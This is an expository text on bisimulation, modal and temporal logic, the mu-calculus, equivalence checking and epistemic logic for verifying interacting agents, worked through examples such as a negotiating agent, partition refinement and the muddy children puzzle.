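# Bisimulation and modal logic for verifying interacting agents

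## What does it mean for two agents to behave the same?

Bisimulation compares two systems step by step. It links a state of one system to a state of the other when each can match any step the other takes and the states they reach are also linked. Modal logic is a family of formal languages for expressing possibility and necessity, and computer scientists use it to specify what a system may, must or must never do. Researchers use both to verify systems with several agents. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts while others act around it, such as a program, a robot or a player in a game.

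It seems fair to say that two programs behave the same if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, provided each runs alone and then stops. This test isn't enough when programs interact. *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2012) gives a small example. One program sets X to 2. Another sets X to 1 and then adds 1 to it. Alone, both leave X at 2. When each runs alongside a third program that also sets X to 2, the first still always ends with X at 2, but the second can end with X at 3, because the third program may act between its two steps. A comparison of interacting programs therefore has to include their intermediate steps.

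### Transition systems and traces

The usual model of those steps is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of steps, each leading from one state to another and labelled with an action. A state may have several steps labelled with the same action, in which case the model does not specify which one happens.

Suppose two agents, P and Q, each negotiate with a partner. An agent and its partner perform each action together, so "accept" happens only if the partner chooses it and the agent's current state allows it.

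```
P:   p0 --offer--> p1      p1 --accept--> p2
                           p1 --reject--> p3

Q:   q0 --offer--> q1      q1 --accept--> q3
     q0 --offer--> q2      q2 --reject--> q4
```

After an offer, P lets the partner choose "accept" or "reject". Q moves on the offer to either q1, which allows only "accept", or q2, which allows only "reject", and the partner cannot see which state Q is in.

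A trace is a sequence of actions that can occur from a given state. P and Q have the same four traces, which are the empty sequence, "offer", "offer, accept" and "offer, reject". Comparing any number of their logs would therefore never reveal a sequence that only one of them can produce. Yet a partner who wants to accept will always succeed with P, but may reach q2 and get stuck with Q. The thesis chapter *Preliminaries* gives this as the core reason that trace equivalence, meaning equality of traces, does not satisfy people who study interactive systems.

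Lecturers often present this classic example as a drinks machine. In Sangiorgi's version, an office replaces its broken machine with one that has already selected tea or coffee by the time the coin is in. Q need not contain a coin-flip or any other unusual mechanism. *Preliminaries* derives a system of the same shape from two philosophers who compete for one fork. The model does not specify who gets it, and an outsider finds out only from what is possible afterwards. Q could also be two components, one that can only accept and one that can only reject, with the offer going to whichever is free.

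### Formulas for what can happen

Attaching facts to states helps us describe the difference between P and Q exactly. Let "open" be true at p1, q1 and q2, where an offer is pending, and let "deal" be true at p2 and q3. A Kripke model consists of states, relations between them and the facts true at each state. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines it with one relation for each agent, which leads from each state to the states that agent considers possible. A transition system has the same mathematical structure, but with one relation for each action.

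Modal logic adds two operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The box, [a]φ, is true at a state when φ holds after every a-step from it. The diamond, ⟨a⟩φ, is true when φ holds after at least one a-step. Each can be defined using the other and "not", since [a]φ means that no a-step leads to a state where φ fails. If ⊤ is a formula that is always true, ⟨accept⟩⊤ means that "accept" is possible now, which is true at p1 and q1 but not at q2. However, [accept]deal is true at q2 because q2 has no "accept" step. For the same reason, an agent that does nothing satisfies any specification made only of boxes.

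The box and diamond can express more than actions. *Mathematical Modal Logic* (Goldblatt, 2005) lists readings in which the box means "in all" and the diamond means "in some", such as "necessarily" and "possibly", or "henceforth" and "eventually". "Agent a knows that" is also a box, because a knows a statement when it holds in all the situations that a cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Temporal logic leaves out the names of the actions and describes how a run unfolds. Amir Pnueli proposed it for concurrent programs in 1977, Goldblatt recounts. It suits operating systems and airline reservation systems, which keep interacting and which nobody expects to terminate. Its formulas are true or false of a path, an infinite sequence of states (a run that has finished simply stays where it is). There are four basic operators:

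- Xφ, "next": φ holds at the next state.
- Fφ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later state.
- Gφ, "always": φ holds now and at every later state.
- φUψ, "until": ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every state before that.

On the run p0, p1, p2, p2 and so on, "X open" and "F deal" are true at the start, and "open U deal" is true from p1 onwards. These operators can be combined to express finer patterns. In *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Penczek use the example of two robots that push a carriage round three positions. If the carriage circles forever, "GF position 2" is true because the carriage returns to position 2 infinitely often, and "FG position 0" is false because it never settles at position 0 for good.

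These operators don't distinguish P from Q. Both agents' paths run through the same sequences of facts, so any formula built from these operators that holds on every path of one holds on every path of the other. To tell the agents apart, we need a way to refer, partway along a path, to the other paths that are still available. Branching-time logics do this with two quantifiers, A for "on every path from here" and E for "on some path from here". The formula EF deal, which means that a deal can eventually happen, is true at the start of both agents. The formula AG(open → EX deal) means that whenever an offer is open, a deal is possible in the next step. It is true of P but false of Q, because at q2 an offer is open and no deal is possible in the next step.

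Model checking means computing whether a given model satisfies a given formula. To check "EF deal" on Q, the algorithm starts with the set of states where "deal" holds, which contains only q3. Each pass then adds every state with a step into the set. The first pass adds q1, the second adds q0, and the third adds nothing, so the computation stops. Since q0 is in the set, the formula is true there. The states left outside, q2 and q4, are the ones from which no deal can follow. Jamroga and Penczek describe this set as a least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the "deal" states and that another pass does not change.

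### Bisimulation

A formula tests one property at a time. Bisimulation compares the two systems as wholes. It is a relation Z between the states of one system and the states of the other which meets three conditions whenever it links a state x to a state y:

1. Same facts: x and y make the same basic facts true.
2. Forth: for every step from x to some x′, there is a step with the same action from y to some y′, and Z links x′ to y′.
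3. Back: for every step from y to some y′, there is a step with the same action from x to some x′, and Z links x′ to y′.

van Benthem (2001), in *Extensive Games as Process Models*, calls the first condition "atomic harmony" and the other two "zigzag clauses". Two states are bisimilar when some bisimulation links them, and two agents are bisimilar when their starting states are.

To prove that two agents are bisimilar, one writes down a candidate relation between their states and checks it pair by pair. Sangiorgi gives an example of two agents that alternate between actions a and b forever. The first has two states, with a leading from state 1 to state 2 and b leading back. The second has three, with a leading from 1 to 2, b from 2 to 3, and a from 3 back to 2. The obvious candidate, which links 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, fails because b takes the agents from the second pair to states 1 and 3, which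 it does not link. With that pair added, every check passes. The three pairs prove that the agents are bisimilar, even though their diagrams have different shapes and their runs never end.

Showing that no bisimulation exists is harder because there are many relations to rule out, but a game makes it easier. A challenger and a matcher start from one state in each system. If a fact holds in one state but not the other, the challenger wins at once. Otherwise the challenger makes a step in either system, the matcher must answer with a step in the other system under the same action, and play continues from the new pair. The matcher loses if no answer exists, and wins if the challenger runs out of moves or play goes on forever. Sobociński, in *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic*, proves that two states are bisimilar exactly when the matcher can always win from them. The matcher can use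 a bisimulation as a strategy by answering every step so that the new pair stays in the relation.

The game on P and Q starts from p0 and q0. The challenger takes Q's "offer" step to q2, and the matcher can only reply with P's step to p1. An offer is open in both states, so the facts agree. The challenger then changes sides and plays "accept" from p1. The matcher loses because q2 has no "accept" step. If the challenger had moved to q1 first, playing "reject" from p1 would also have won.

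This win translates into a formula:

[offer](⟨accept⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨reject⟩⊤)

The formula "after every offer, both 'accept' and 'reject' are possible" is true at p0 and false at q0. A theorem of Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner gives the conditions under which such a separating formula must exist, and it covers this case.

### One-way simulation, and how fine to cut

Dropping the "back" condition gives a simulation, where y simulates x if y can match every step of x and keep doing so from the states they reach. P simulates Q, because every step of Q has a match when q0 is linked to p0, q1 and q2 are both linked to p1, and the end states are linked to their counterparts. Q does not simulate P, because whichever state Q moves to on the offer lacks one of the two replies that p1 allows. Simulation in one direction is enough for some purposes. For example, if P simulates Q and no run of P reaches a forbidden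 state, then no run of Q does either. But P can simulate Q even if Q stops where P could continue, because a state with no steps leaves nothing to match.

Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Let R be a copy of P with one extra "offer" step, to an open state where R hangs. R simulates P by ignoring the extra step, and P simulates R because p1 can match a state that does nothing. In the bisimulation game, however, the challenger moves R into the hanging state, and the matcher has to reply with p1. The challenger then switches to P and plays "accept", which the hanging state can't match. *Preliminaries* gives the same example with a troll who takes the philosophers' fork and does nothing with it. The challenger wins only because it can switch systems. *Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (2020) explains that the challenger may choose either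 system each round in a bisimulation game, but must stay in one system throughout a simulation game.

So bisimilarity is stricter than mutual simulation, which in turn is stricter than equality of traces. (All three coincide, facts aside, when no state has two steps with the same action.)

Bisimilarity, the strictest of them, may not always be the right one. Suppose two agents both greet the partner before the offer, and both end up allowing only "accept" or only "reject". One commits to its reply at the greeting, the other at the offer. The challenger can exploit this difference in timing, so the agents are not bisimilar. A partner who goes through the negotiation once cannot detect the difference, because both agents allow only the offer after the greeting and only one reply after the offer, which may be either. Sangiorgi mentions comparisons that would equate these two agents and still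 separate P from Q, for instance by recording with each trace the set of actions available at its end. He cites bisimilarity's mathematical robustness and its proof method in its favour. Sobociński calls it the finest "reasonable" equivalence, one that depends on behaviour and ignores how the states are laid out. A coarser comparison of behaviour will not distinguish two bisimilar agents, but a failure of bisimilarity may or may not matter to anyone who deals with the agents.

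### Where the idea came from

Researchers in computer science, modal logic and set theory each discovered bisimulation independently, according to *Origins of Bisimulation and Coinduction*. In 1976, the modal logician Johan van Benthem had a closely related notion, which he called a p-relation.

Computer scientists reached bisimulation through simulation. In 1970 Milner, then at Swansea, wrote a memo about programmers who store data in an awkward form for speed but think about it in a natural one. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces the handwritten memo and explains its example, a program that replaces every occurrence of a character with a given string. Replacing "o" with "bar", for instance, turns "foo" into "fbarbar". The real program works on arrays, but the programmer has in mind an ideal, unwritten program that works on strings. Milner defined simulation to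 make the correspondence between the two programs explicit, and used it to transfer a proof of correctness from the ideal program to the real one.

By 1980 Milner was studying processes that interact, and he and Hennessy defined their equivalence in stages. At stage 0 all processes are equivalent. At stage n+1 two processes are equivalent if each can match the other's steps and arrive at processes equivalent at stage n. Two processes are equivalent overall if they are equivalent at every stage. Jeffrey (2011), in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010*, quotes Milner's memory of David Park, who was staying in his house and reading his book, coming down to breakfast and telling him that something was wrong, "this isn't a maximal fixed point". Park had seen that pairs equivalent at every finite stage could still fail one more round of matching. This cannot happen if each state has only finitely many next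 states for each action, but in general the staged definition counts too many pairs as equivalent. Park's 1981 paper introduced the word "bisimulation" for a relation in which any two related processes can match each other's steps and arrive at related processes, which removes the need for stages. Jeffrey considers the technical flaw less important than the lack of a proof technique in the staged definition, the same technique that settled the case of the alternating agents with three pairs.

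## Why do equivalent systems satisfy the same formulas, and how is equivalence computed?

The challenger's win on P and Q translated into a formula that is true of one agent and false of the other. Hennessy and Milner proved that such a formula exists whenever two agents are not bisimilar, provided that the agents are image-finite, which means that every state has only finitely many next states for each action. The Hennessy–Milner theorem states that two states of image-finite systems are bisimilar exactly when they are modally equivalent, that is, when they satisfy the same formulas built from basic facts, "and", "or", "not", boxes and diamonds.

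The theorem is useful in both directions. An engineer who has checked a formula on one agent need not check it again on a bisimilar one. When two agents are not bisimilar, some formula is true of one and false of the other, and the engineer can use it to see how they differ.

### Both directions of the proof

We show that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas by working up from short formulas to long ones. Let a bisimulation link x to y. The two states agree on the basic facts by definition, and if they agree on φ and ψ, they also agree on "not φ" and "φ and ψ". If ⟨a⟩φ holds at x, some a-step leads from x to a state x′ where φ holds. By the "forth" condition, y has an a-step to a state y′ linked to x′. Linked states already agree on the shorter formula φ, so φ holds at y′ and ⟨a⟩φ holds at y. The "back" condition gives the same result from y to x. Going from bisimilarity to agreement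 on formulas doesn't require image-finiteness.

For the other direction, we show that modal equivalence is itself a bisimulation. Suppose it is not. Then there are modally equivalent states x and y such that x has an a-step to some x′, but no a-step from y leads to a state modally equivalent to x′. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the states that y can reach by a. For each yᵢ, some formula φᵢ is true at x′ and false at yᵢ. The formula ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is then true at x and false at y, which contradicts their modal equivalence. On P and Q, applying this construction to the step from q0 to q2 gives the formula ⟨offer⟩¬⟨accept⟩⊤. It is true at q0 and false at p0, whose only "offer" step leads to p1.

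Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, reaches the same result by giving each state a characteristic formula that describes everything it can do within a given number of steps. The formula ⊥ is never true, so [a]⊥ means that no a-step is possible. If we ignore facts, the one-step formula for p1 is ⟨accept⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨reject⟩⊤ ∧ [offer]⊥. Writing C for that formula, the two-step formula for p0 is ⟨offer⟩C ∧ [offer]C ∧ [accept]⊥ ∧ [reject]⊥. A state satisfies another state's n-step formula exactly when the two are equivalent at stage n of Milner's original definition.

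No fixed number of steps is enough to tell apart every pair of inequivalent systems. Amadio shows this by nesting the pattern of P and Q inside itself. At each level, one agent can still act as either lower-level agent after its step, while the other agent's step commits it to one of them. The two agents at level n agree for n steps and differ at the next.

### When a state has infinitely many next states

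The proof collected one formula for each next state of y and joined them with "and". If y has infinitely many next states, the resulting formula may be infinitely long, which ordinary modal logic does not allow.

Amadio's example shows that the theorem fails in this case. In one tree, the root starts one branch of each finite length, and every step is labelled b. A second tree is the same except for one extra branch that never ends. In the bisimulation game, the challenger steps onto the infinite branch. The matcher has to choose a finite branch and eventually gets stuck, so the two roots are not bisimilar. But every formula nests its boxes and diamonds to some finite depth n, and its truth depends only on the first n steps. A finite branch longer than n looks the same to that depth as the infinite one, so the two roots satisfy the same formulas. Pairs like this led Park to object to Milner's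 stages.

Two extensions of the logic repair the mismatch. The first allows infinite conjunctions, which makes modal equivalence coincide with bisimilarity on all transition systems. For example, "after some b-step, one more b-step is possible, and two more, and three more, and so on" is true only of the tree with the infinite branch. The second adds an operator for unlimited repetition, which separates these two trees with a finite formula.

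### Choosing a specification language

Specifications can also use first-order logic, which describes states and steps directly with "for all" and "there exists". Every modal formula has a first-order translation, in which ⟨a⟩φ becomes "there is a state y such that an a-step leads from x to y and φ holds at y". First-order logic can express more, for example that an a-step leads from x back to x. An agent with one state and such a loop is bisimilar to an agent that moves by a-steps along an endless row of states, but only the first has this property.

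According to van Benthem's theorem, modal formulas express exactly the first-order properties of states that are bisimulation-invariant, meaning that they never differ between bisimilar states. Eric Rosen showed in 1997 that this remains true when only finite systems are considered. Modal logic can therefore express every first-order specification that depends only on behaviour and not on how the states are laid out. It also has an algorithm for deciding whether a specification is consistent, which first-order logic cannot have in general. However, the theorem doesn't provide an automatic translation from first-order to modal logic, since no algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether it is bisimulation-invariant.

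Neither language can express "a deal can eventually happen", because that requires "after some number of steps" with no limit on the number. The modal mu-calculus can express it. Its formula μX.φ stands for the smallest set of states X that equals the set where φ holds, and νX.φ stands for the largest. These sets are guaranteed to exist because X must lie under an even number of negations in φ. If ◇X means that at least one step, of any kind, leads to a state in X, then μX.(deal ∨ ◇X) is the earlier formula EF deal, and the backward search from the "deal" states computes it. The formula νX.⟨b⟩X means that b-steps can go on forever, and it distinguishes the two trees above.

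In 1996, David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz proved the counterpart of van Benthem's theorem for monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic by quantifying over sets of states. A property in that logic is bisimulation-invariant exactly when some mu-calculus formula expresses it. The mu-calculus therefore covers all the temporal operators and path quantifiers introduced earlier. If a designer needs a property that the mu-calculus cannot express, that property either distinguishes between bisimilar systems or requires something beyond monadic second-order logic, such as unbounded counting.

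Groote and de Vink (2026), in *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, describe a practical case of that last kind. mCRL2 is a language and toolset for modelling systems that exchange messages, and its version of the mu-calculus lets formulas carry data. For example, one formula keeps a counter that rises with each "up" action and falls with each "down", and requires the counter to be above zero whenever "down" happens. Because fixed points have a reputation for being difficult, the developers tried several times to design an easier logic, but they found the mu-calculus hard to improve on. Users analysing real systems regularly write formulas hundreds of lines long, although the developers had expected formulas to stay small.

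The mu-calculus also makes it possible to describe a whole finite system in one finite formula. Amadio proves that every state of a finite system has a characteristic formula that uses only greatest fixed points, and that the states satisfying it are exactly the ones bisimilar to the original. For the two-state agent that alternates between a and b, the formula is

νX.([b]⊥ ∧ ⟨a⟩Y ∧ [a]Y), where Y stands for [a]⊥ ∧ ⟨b⟩X ∧ [b]X.

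The three-state alternating agent satisfies it too. Checking equivalence with a finite system is thus a special case of model checking.

Amadio's model checker for the mu-calculus unfolds fixed points and records the states at which it has unfolded each one. If it returns to a recorded state, the check succeeds for a greatest fixed point and fails for a least one, so the procedure terminates on finite systems. The usual time bounds are polynomial in the size of the system but exponential in the alternation depth, which counts how often nested least and greatest fixed points alternate.

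A designer may also want a weaker language. Amadio shows that formulas built only from "and" and diamonds correspond to simulation, and that formulas that only list possible sequences of actions correspond to traces. The agent R, which was P with an extra "offer" step into a hanging state, satisfies the same formulas of the first kind as P. Telling them apart requires negation, as in ⟨offer⟩¬⟨accept⟩⊤.

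### Replacing one part of a system

The Hennessy–Milner theorem concerns agents on their own, but most agents run inside a larger system. In Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), a small language for writing processes, either of two parallel processes can move alone, or both can move together when one performs an action and the other the matching co-action, as with sending and receiving.

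Suppose x and y are bisimilar and each runs in parallel with the same environment e. Link the combined state "x with e" to "y with e", and do this for every bisimilar pair and every environment. This relation is a bisimulation:

- If e moves alone, the same move is available on the other side, and x and y are still bisimilar.
- If x moves alone, y has a matching move to a state bisimilar to the new one.
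- If x and e move together, y matches x's half of the step and e makes the same move as before.

The same reasoning applies to moves that start on y's side. Amadio proves that the other CCS operators, including choice and the hiding of a channel, also preserve bisimilarity. Replacing an agent with a bisimilar one anywhere in a larger system therefore does not change which modal or mu-calculus formulas the whole system satisfies. However, if the agents have their own goals, the replacement may disrupt an equilibrium among them.

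Replacing components with smaller bisimilar ones can save a great deal of work, because the number of joint states multiplies with each component. Ten independent copies of the three-state alternating agent have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, while ten copies of the bisimilar two-state agent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When a supplier delivers a new version of one component, only that component has to be compared with the old version. If the two are bisimilar, the results already proved about the whole system carry over.

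### Partition refinement

Writing down a bisimulation by hand requires a good guess. Partition refinement finds the largest one automatically for finite systems. It starts by treating all states as equivalent and separates them whenever it finds a difference. On the nine states of P and Q, with facts left aside, it runs as follows:

```
start:                 {p0 p1 p2 p3 q0 q1 q2 q3 q4}
by available actions:  {p0 q0} {p1} {q1} {q2} {p2 p3 q3 q4}
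by blocks reached:     {p0} {q0} {p1} {q1} {q2} {p2 p3 q3 q4}
```

The first split groups states that have the same actions available. The second separates states whose actions lead to different blocks. An "offer" leads from p0 to the block of p1, but from q0 to the blocks of q1 and q2, so p0 and q0 are separated. The four end states have no steps and stay together. Another pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with six blocks, and P and Q are not bisimilar. If the algorithm also compares the facts true at each state, the end states split according to whether a deal holds. This makes seven blocks, and P and Q are still not bisimilar.

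The algorithm is correct because it only separates states that some formula distinguishes, and once it stops, any two states in the same block can match each other's steps into the same blocks. Being in the same block is therefore a bisimulation. Merging each block into one state gives the smallest system with the same behaviour.

Let n be the number of states and m the number of steps. Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka's algorithm takes time of order n·m in the worst case. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced this to order m·log n in 1987. When a block splits, their algorithm uses the smaller part to look for further splits. Each time a state is in a part used this way, its block is at most half as large as the time before, so this happens at most about log₂ n times per state. For a million states and ten million steps, n·m is ten trillion, while m·log₂ n is about 200 million. Comparing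 traces, the loosest of the three comparisons, is much harder in the worst case than checking bisimilarity, the strictest. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms can take exponential time.

### Ignoring internal steps

Strong bisimilarity, the form used so far, counts every step. An implementation usually takes many steps that are not in its specification, such as resending a lost message. Process languages label all such steps with one internal action, τ, which no partner can observe or take part in.

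Weak bisimulation allows an action a in one system to be matched in the other by any number of internal steps, then a, then any number of internal steps. A single internal step may be matched by several or by none, so "a, then an internal step, then b" is equivalent to "a, then b". Internal steps can still make two systems inequivalent. In Amadio's example, a drinks machine that lets the customer choose between tea and coffee is not weakly bisimilar to one that first settles the choice by an internal step.

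Weak bisimilarity has two drawbacks for verification. First, parallel composition preserves it but unrestricted choice does not, so weakly bisimilar processes cannot always replace each other. For example, a process that performs an internal step and then *a* is weakly bisimilar to one that performs *a* directly. If *b* is added as an alternative to each, the first process can take its internal step and silently lose the option of *b*, which the second cannot do. Amadio notes that most applications avoid this problem because their choices always begin with a visible action. Second, an agent that takes internal steps forever is weakly bisimilar to one that has stopped, because the stopped agent can match each internal step by doing nothing. Engineers who must rule out endless internal computation need a version of the definition that accounts for it.

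Branching bisimulation is stricter than weak bisimulation. If x makes a step and y makes internal steps before matching it, y must remain equivalent to x throughout those internal steps. Suppose that after an offer, agent S allows "reject" but can also move by an internal step to a state that allows only "accept". Agent T is a copy of S with an additional "offer" step directly to an accept-only state. The two are weakly bisimilar, because S can match T's additional step by making the offer and then the internal step. They aren't branching bisimilar, because S must pass through a state where "reject" is possible, which T's additional offer bypasses.

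Groote and de Vink recall that their community once believed this distinction did not matter for practical systems. They later found that Peterson's algorithm, a standard method for keeping two processes from using a resource at the same time, reduces to slightly different systems under the two equivalences.

### Equivalence checking in mCRL2

The original plan for μCRL, the predecessor of mCRL2, was to model an implementation and a specification, hide the implementation's internal actions, and prove the two weakly or branching bisimilar. The hardest test of this plan was a protocol from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks, for sending data over an unreliable line. The researchers found that one command could leave the protocol resending data that the other side would never acknowledge, so no new data got through. Tanenbaum replied that this could not be important, since a decade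 of implementations had not revealed it. The error occurs only if an acknowledgement is lost at exactly the right moment, and traffic in the opposite direction ends the blockage. A corrected protocol is branching bisimilar to a simple queue that holds twice as many messages as the protocol's window, the number of messages a sender may have unacknowledged. The proof appeared 14 years after work on the protocol began.

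Groote and de Vink report that equivalence proofs turned out to be cumbersome, mainly because it is hard to write a specification that behaves exactly like an implementation. A formula, by contrast, only has to state the property that matters. Model checking has since become an indispensable part of the mCRL2 toolset. The toolset first rewrites a model as a list of rules, each with a condition, an action and an effect on the state, and then applies the rules from the initial state until it finds no new states. The first realistic run of μCRL produced 74 states and took many hours. The current tools can generate more than 100,000 states per second, but many models still have too many states to list.

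Checking an equivalence or a formula can only be as informative as the model. In the 1990s the group wrote a 169-page model of a handheld communication device, and when they used it to test the device's infrared software, they discovered that the model could deadlock. Groote and de Vink conclude that being formal does not make a description correct, and they recommend writing the properties separately from the model so that checking them against each other can expose errors in either.

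### Actions that happen at the same time

An ordinary transition system represents two simultaneous actions as a choice between two orders. If one agent does *a* while another does *b*, the model has a square of four states, with *a* then *b* along one side and *b* then *a* along the other. Two agents that must take turns using a single tool produce the same square, so bisimilarity equates the two situations.

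A higher-dimensional automaton distinguishes them. It fills in the square exactly when the actions can overlap, and it uses a cube for three simultaneous actions and higher-dimensional cubes for more. A path through the automaton records the start and end of each action. The sequence "a starts, b starts, a ends, b ends" is possible only in the filled square. ST-bisimilarity requires related paths to agree on all starts and ends and to be extendable in matching ways.

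There are finer differences, which only appear when an observer can revise the past. Compare two systems:

- The first has two branches. In one, a runs alongside a choice between b and c. In the other, b runs alongside a choice between a and c.
- The second has the same two branches and a third, in which a runs alongside b and c never occurs.

Suppose a and b have both started in the third branch. If we undo the start of either one, leaving only the other running, c cannot start. In the first system, every branch lets c start after we undo one of the two. Hereditary history-preserving bisimilarity distinguishes the systems because it also requires related paths to match when starts are undone. It is the finest equivalence in the standard classification.

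Zouari, van Glabbeek and Ziemiański (2026), in *Bisimulations and Modal Logics for Higher Dimensional Automata*, define several new equivalences between these two. Earlier definitions treated two kinds of change to a path as one operation: swapping two neighbouring starts or two neighbouring ends, and turning consecutive actions into overlapping ones or the reverse. The paper separates these changes, so a definition can require some of them without the others. It gives examples that distinguish most of the equivalences and leaves open whether one pair coincides.

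It also provides the first modal logic that matches the finest equivalence on higher-dimensional automata. Its formulas are true or false of paths, and it has a diamond for each operation, such as extending, swapping or undoing. Leaving out some diamonds gives the logic for a coarser equivalence. The proof again uses the Hennessy–Milner argument, with infinite conjunctions in place of image-finiteness. To motivate the finer equivalences, Zouari and colleagues cite work by Aubert, Horne and Johansen in which equivalences that distinguish overlap from interleaving revealed additional attacks on privacy protocols. They leave verification tools based on the new equivalences to future work.

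### Machine-checked theory

A computer can check the general theorems in this section as well as the particular systems that mCRL2 analyses. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. CSLib, a computer science library written in Lean, defines strong and weak bisimilarity, simulation and trace equivalence once for all transition systems. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) reports proofs that bisimilarity is strictly finer than trace equivalence and that every operator of CCS preserves bisimilarity, which is the replacement result above. It also reports soundness proofs for two shortcuts. One lets a proof stop as soon as it reaches two states already known to be bisimilar. The other simplifies weak bisimulation by making the challenger move one step at a time. Lean's automation shortened some of the bisimilarity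 proofs by 15 to 39 lines. Other contributors have since built Hennessy–Milner logic on the same definitions.

*A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (Burrieza, Soler-Toscano and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) presents a logic whose formulas can describe bisimulation itself. They are evaluated on two models and a relation between them. The logic adds a box, [b]φ, which is true at a state of the first model when φ holds at every state of the second that the relation links to it. With ⟨b⟩ as the corresponding diamond, the "back" condition becomes the formula ⟨b⟩◇p → ◇⟨b⟩p. This means that if a linked state has a step to a state where p holds, then the current state has a step to a state linked to one where p holds. The "forth" condition and agreement on basic facts have their own formulas, and omitting the formula for "back" gives the logic of simulations.

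The logic has a complete set of axioms, so every formula that holds for all bisimulations can be proved from them. Deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, as it is for basic modal logic. Burrieza and colleagues checked their results with the proof assistant Isabelle, found flaws and unjustified steps in their handwritten proofs, and reworked parts of the completeness argument as a result.

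## How is what agents know stated and checked?

A partner who wants to accept can get stuck with agent Q because they do not know which state the offer led to. In epistemic logic, the box K_a means "agent a knows that", and K_aφ is true at a world when φ holds at every world that a cannot tell apart from it. An engineer can use this box to require that the partner knows whether "accept" is possible, or that an eavesdropper never learns a key.

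### Knowledge as available information

An example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues has two processors and three variables x, y and z, each 0 or 1. Processor a reads x and y, and processor b reads y and z. In the world 010, where only y is 1, a cannot rule out 011. So a knows that y is 1 but does not know the value of z. It also knows that b knows the value of z, since b reads z in both worlds.

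"Cannot tell apart" is an equivalence relation. Every world is indistinguishable from itself, the relation runs both ways, and it carries over from one pair of worlds to the next. Models of this kind validate five principles, which together make up the system S5:

- If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- An agent knows every formula that is true in all models.
- Whatever an agent knows is true.
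- If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

Beliefs can be false, so logics of belief only require that an agent does not believe a contradiction.

The first two principles make every agent a perfect reasoner. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would also know which weekday 26 July 5018 falls on. An intruder who sees the product of two large primes would know the primes, even though cryptography relies on nobody being able to compute them in a reasonable time. K_a therefore describes the information an agent has, whether or not the agent can use it. If an engineer proves that an agent does not know a fact, the agent cannot deduce it however long it reasons, but a proof that the agent does know it does not show that the agent can work the fact out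 in time.

An algorithm can check a formula on a finite model by labeling each world with the subformulas true there, starting with the shortest. It labels a world with K_aφ ("agent a knows φ") if every world that agent a cannot tell apart from it already has the label φ. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but a model with n yes-or-no facts may have 2ⁿ worlds.

### From runs to worlds

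Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set out the standard way to obtain these worlds from a working system in a 1995 textbook. In their interpreted systems, each agent has a local state, which holds all the information available to it, and a global state combines the local states with the state of the environment. A run is one complete history of the system, and a point is a run together with a time. The points are the worlds, and an agent cannot tell two points apart when its local state is the same at both. (The local states can also serve as the corners of a geometric model, a simplicial complex, that represents the same knowledge.)

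Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, let the modeller choose how much an agent remembers of its history. An agent that remembers every message can tell more points apart, and so knows more, than one that remembers only the latest. What agents know also depends on which runs the modeller includes. If a message is lost in some run and the sender receives no sign of the loss, the sender does not know that the message arrived, even in runs where it did. If the modeller leaves out all such runs, the same sender with the same program knows that the message arrived.

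### Common knowledge and distributed knowledge

"Everyone in the group knows φ" is short for the conjunction of K_aφ over all members a. Common knowledge requires that everyone knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a model, φ is common knowledge at a world if it is true at every world reachable from there by steps, each linking two worlds that some member cannot tell apart. An ordinary graph search can check this. In the mu-calculus, common knowledge of φ is νX.E(φ ∧ X), where E means "everyone knows".

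A group has distributed knowledge of φ at a world if φ is true at every world that none of its members can tell apart from it. Suppose Alice and Betty each have a daughter who is at either the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to call her own mother if she is at the playground without the other. Neither mother gets a call, so Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can conclude the converse. If they talk, they will learn that the girls are together, which neither knows alone.

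If a fact is common knowledge in a group, then everyone in the group knows it, and if everyone knows it, the group has distributed knowledge of it. Halpern and Moses note that these notions coincide for processors whose knowledge is the contents of one shared memory, but differ when each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network.

### The muddy children

Of three children, a, b and c, only a and b have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time.

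We can write each world as three digits, for a, b and c in that order, with 1 for muddy. The actual world is 110. No child can tell apart two worlds that differ only in her own digit.

```
at the start:             000 100 010 001 110 101 011 111
after the announcement:       100 010 001 110 101 011 111
after the first silence:                  110 101 011 111
```

The announcement removes 000. In the world 100, child a would see two clean foreheads and know that she was muddy, as would b in 010 and c in 001. When nobody answers "yes" to the first question, everyone discards these three worlds. Child a had only 010 as an alternative to 110, so she now knows that she is muddy, and b knows the same about herself. Both answer "yes" to the second question. Until they answer, c considers 111 possible, but in that world nobody could have said "yes" yet, so she learns from their answers that she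 is clean.

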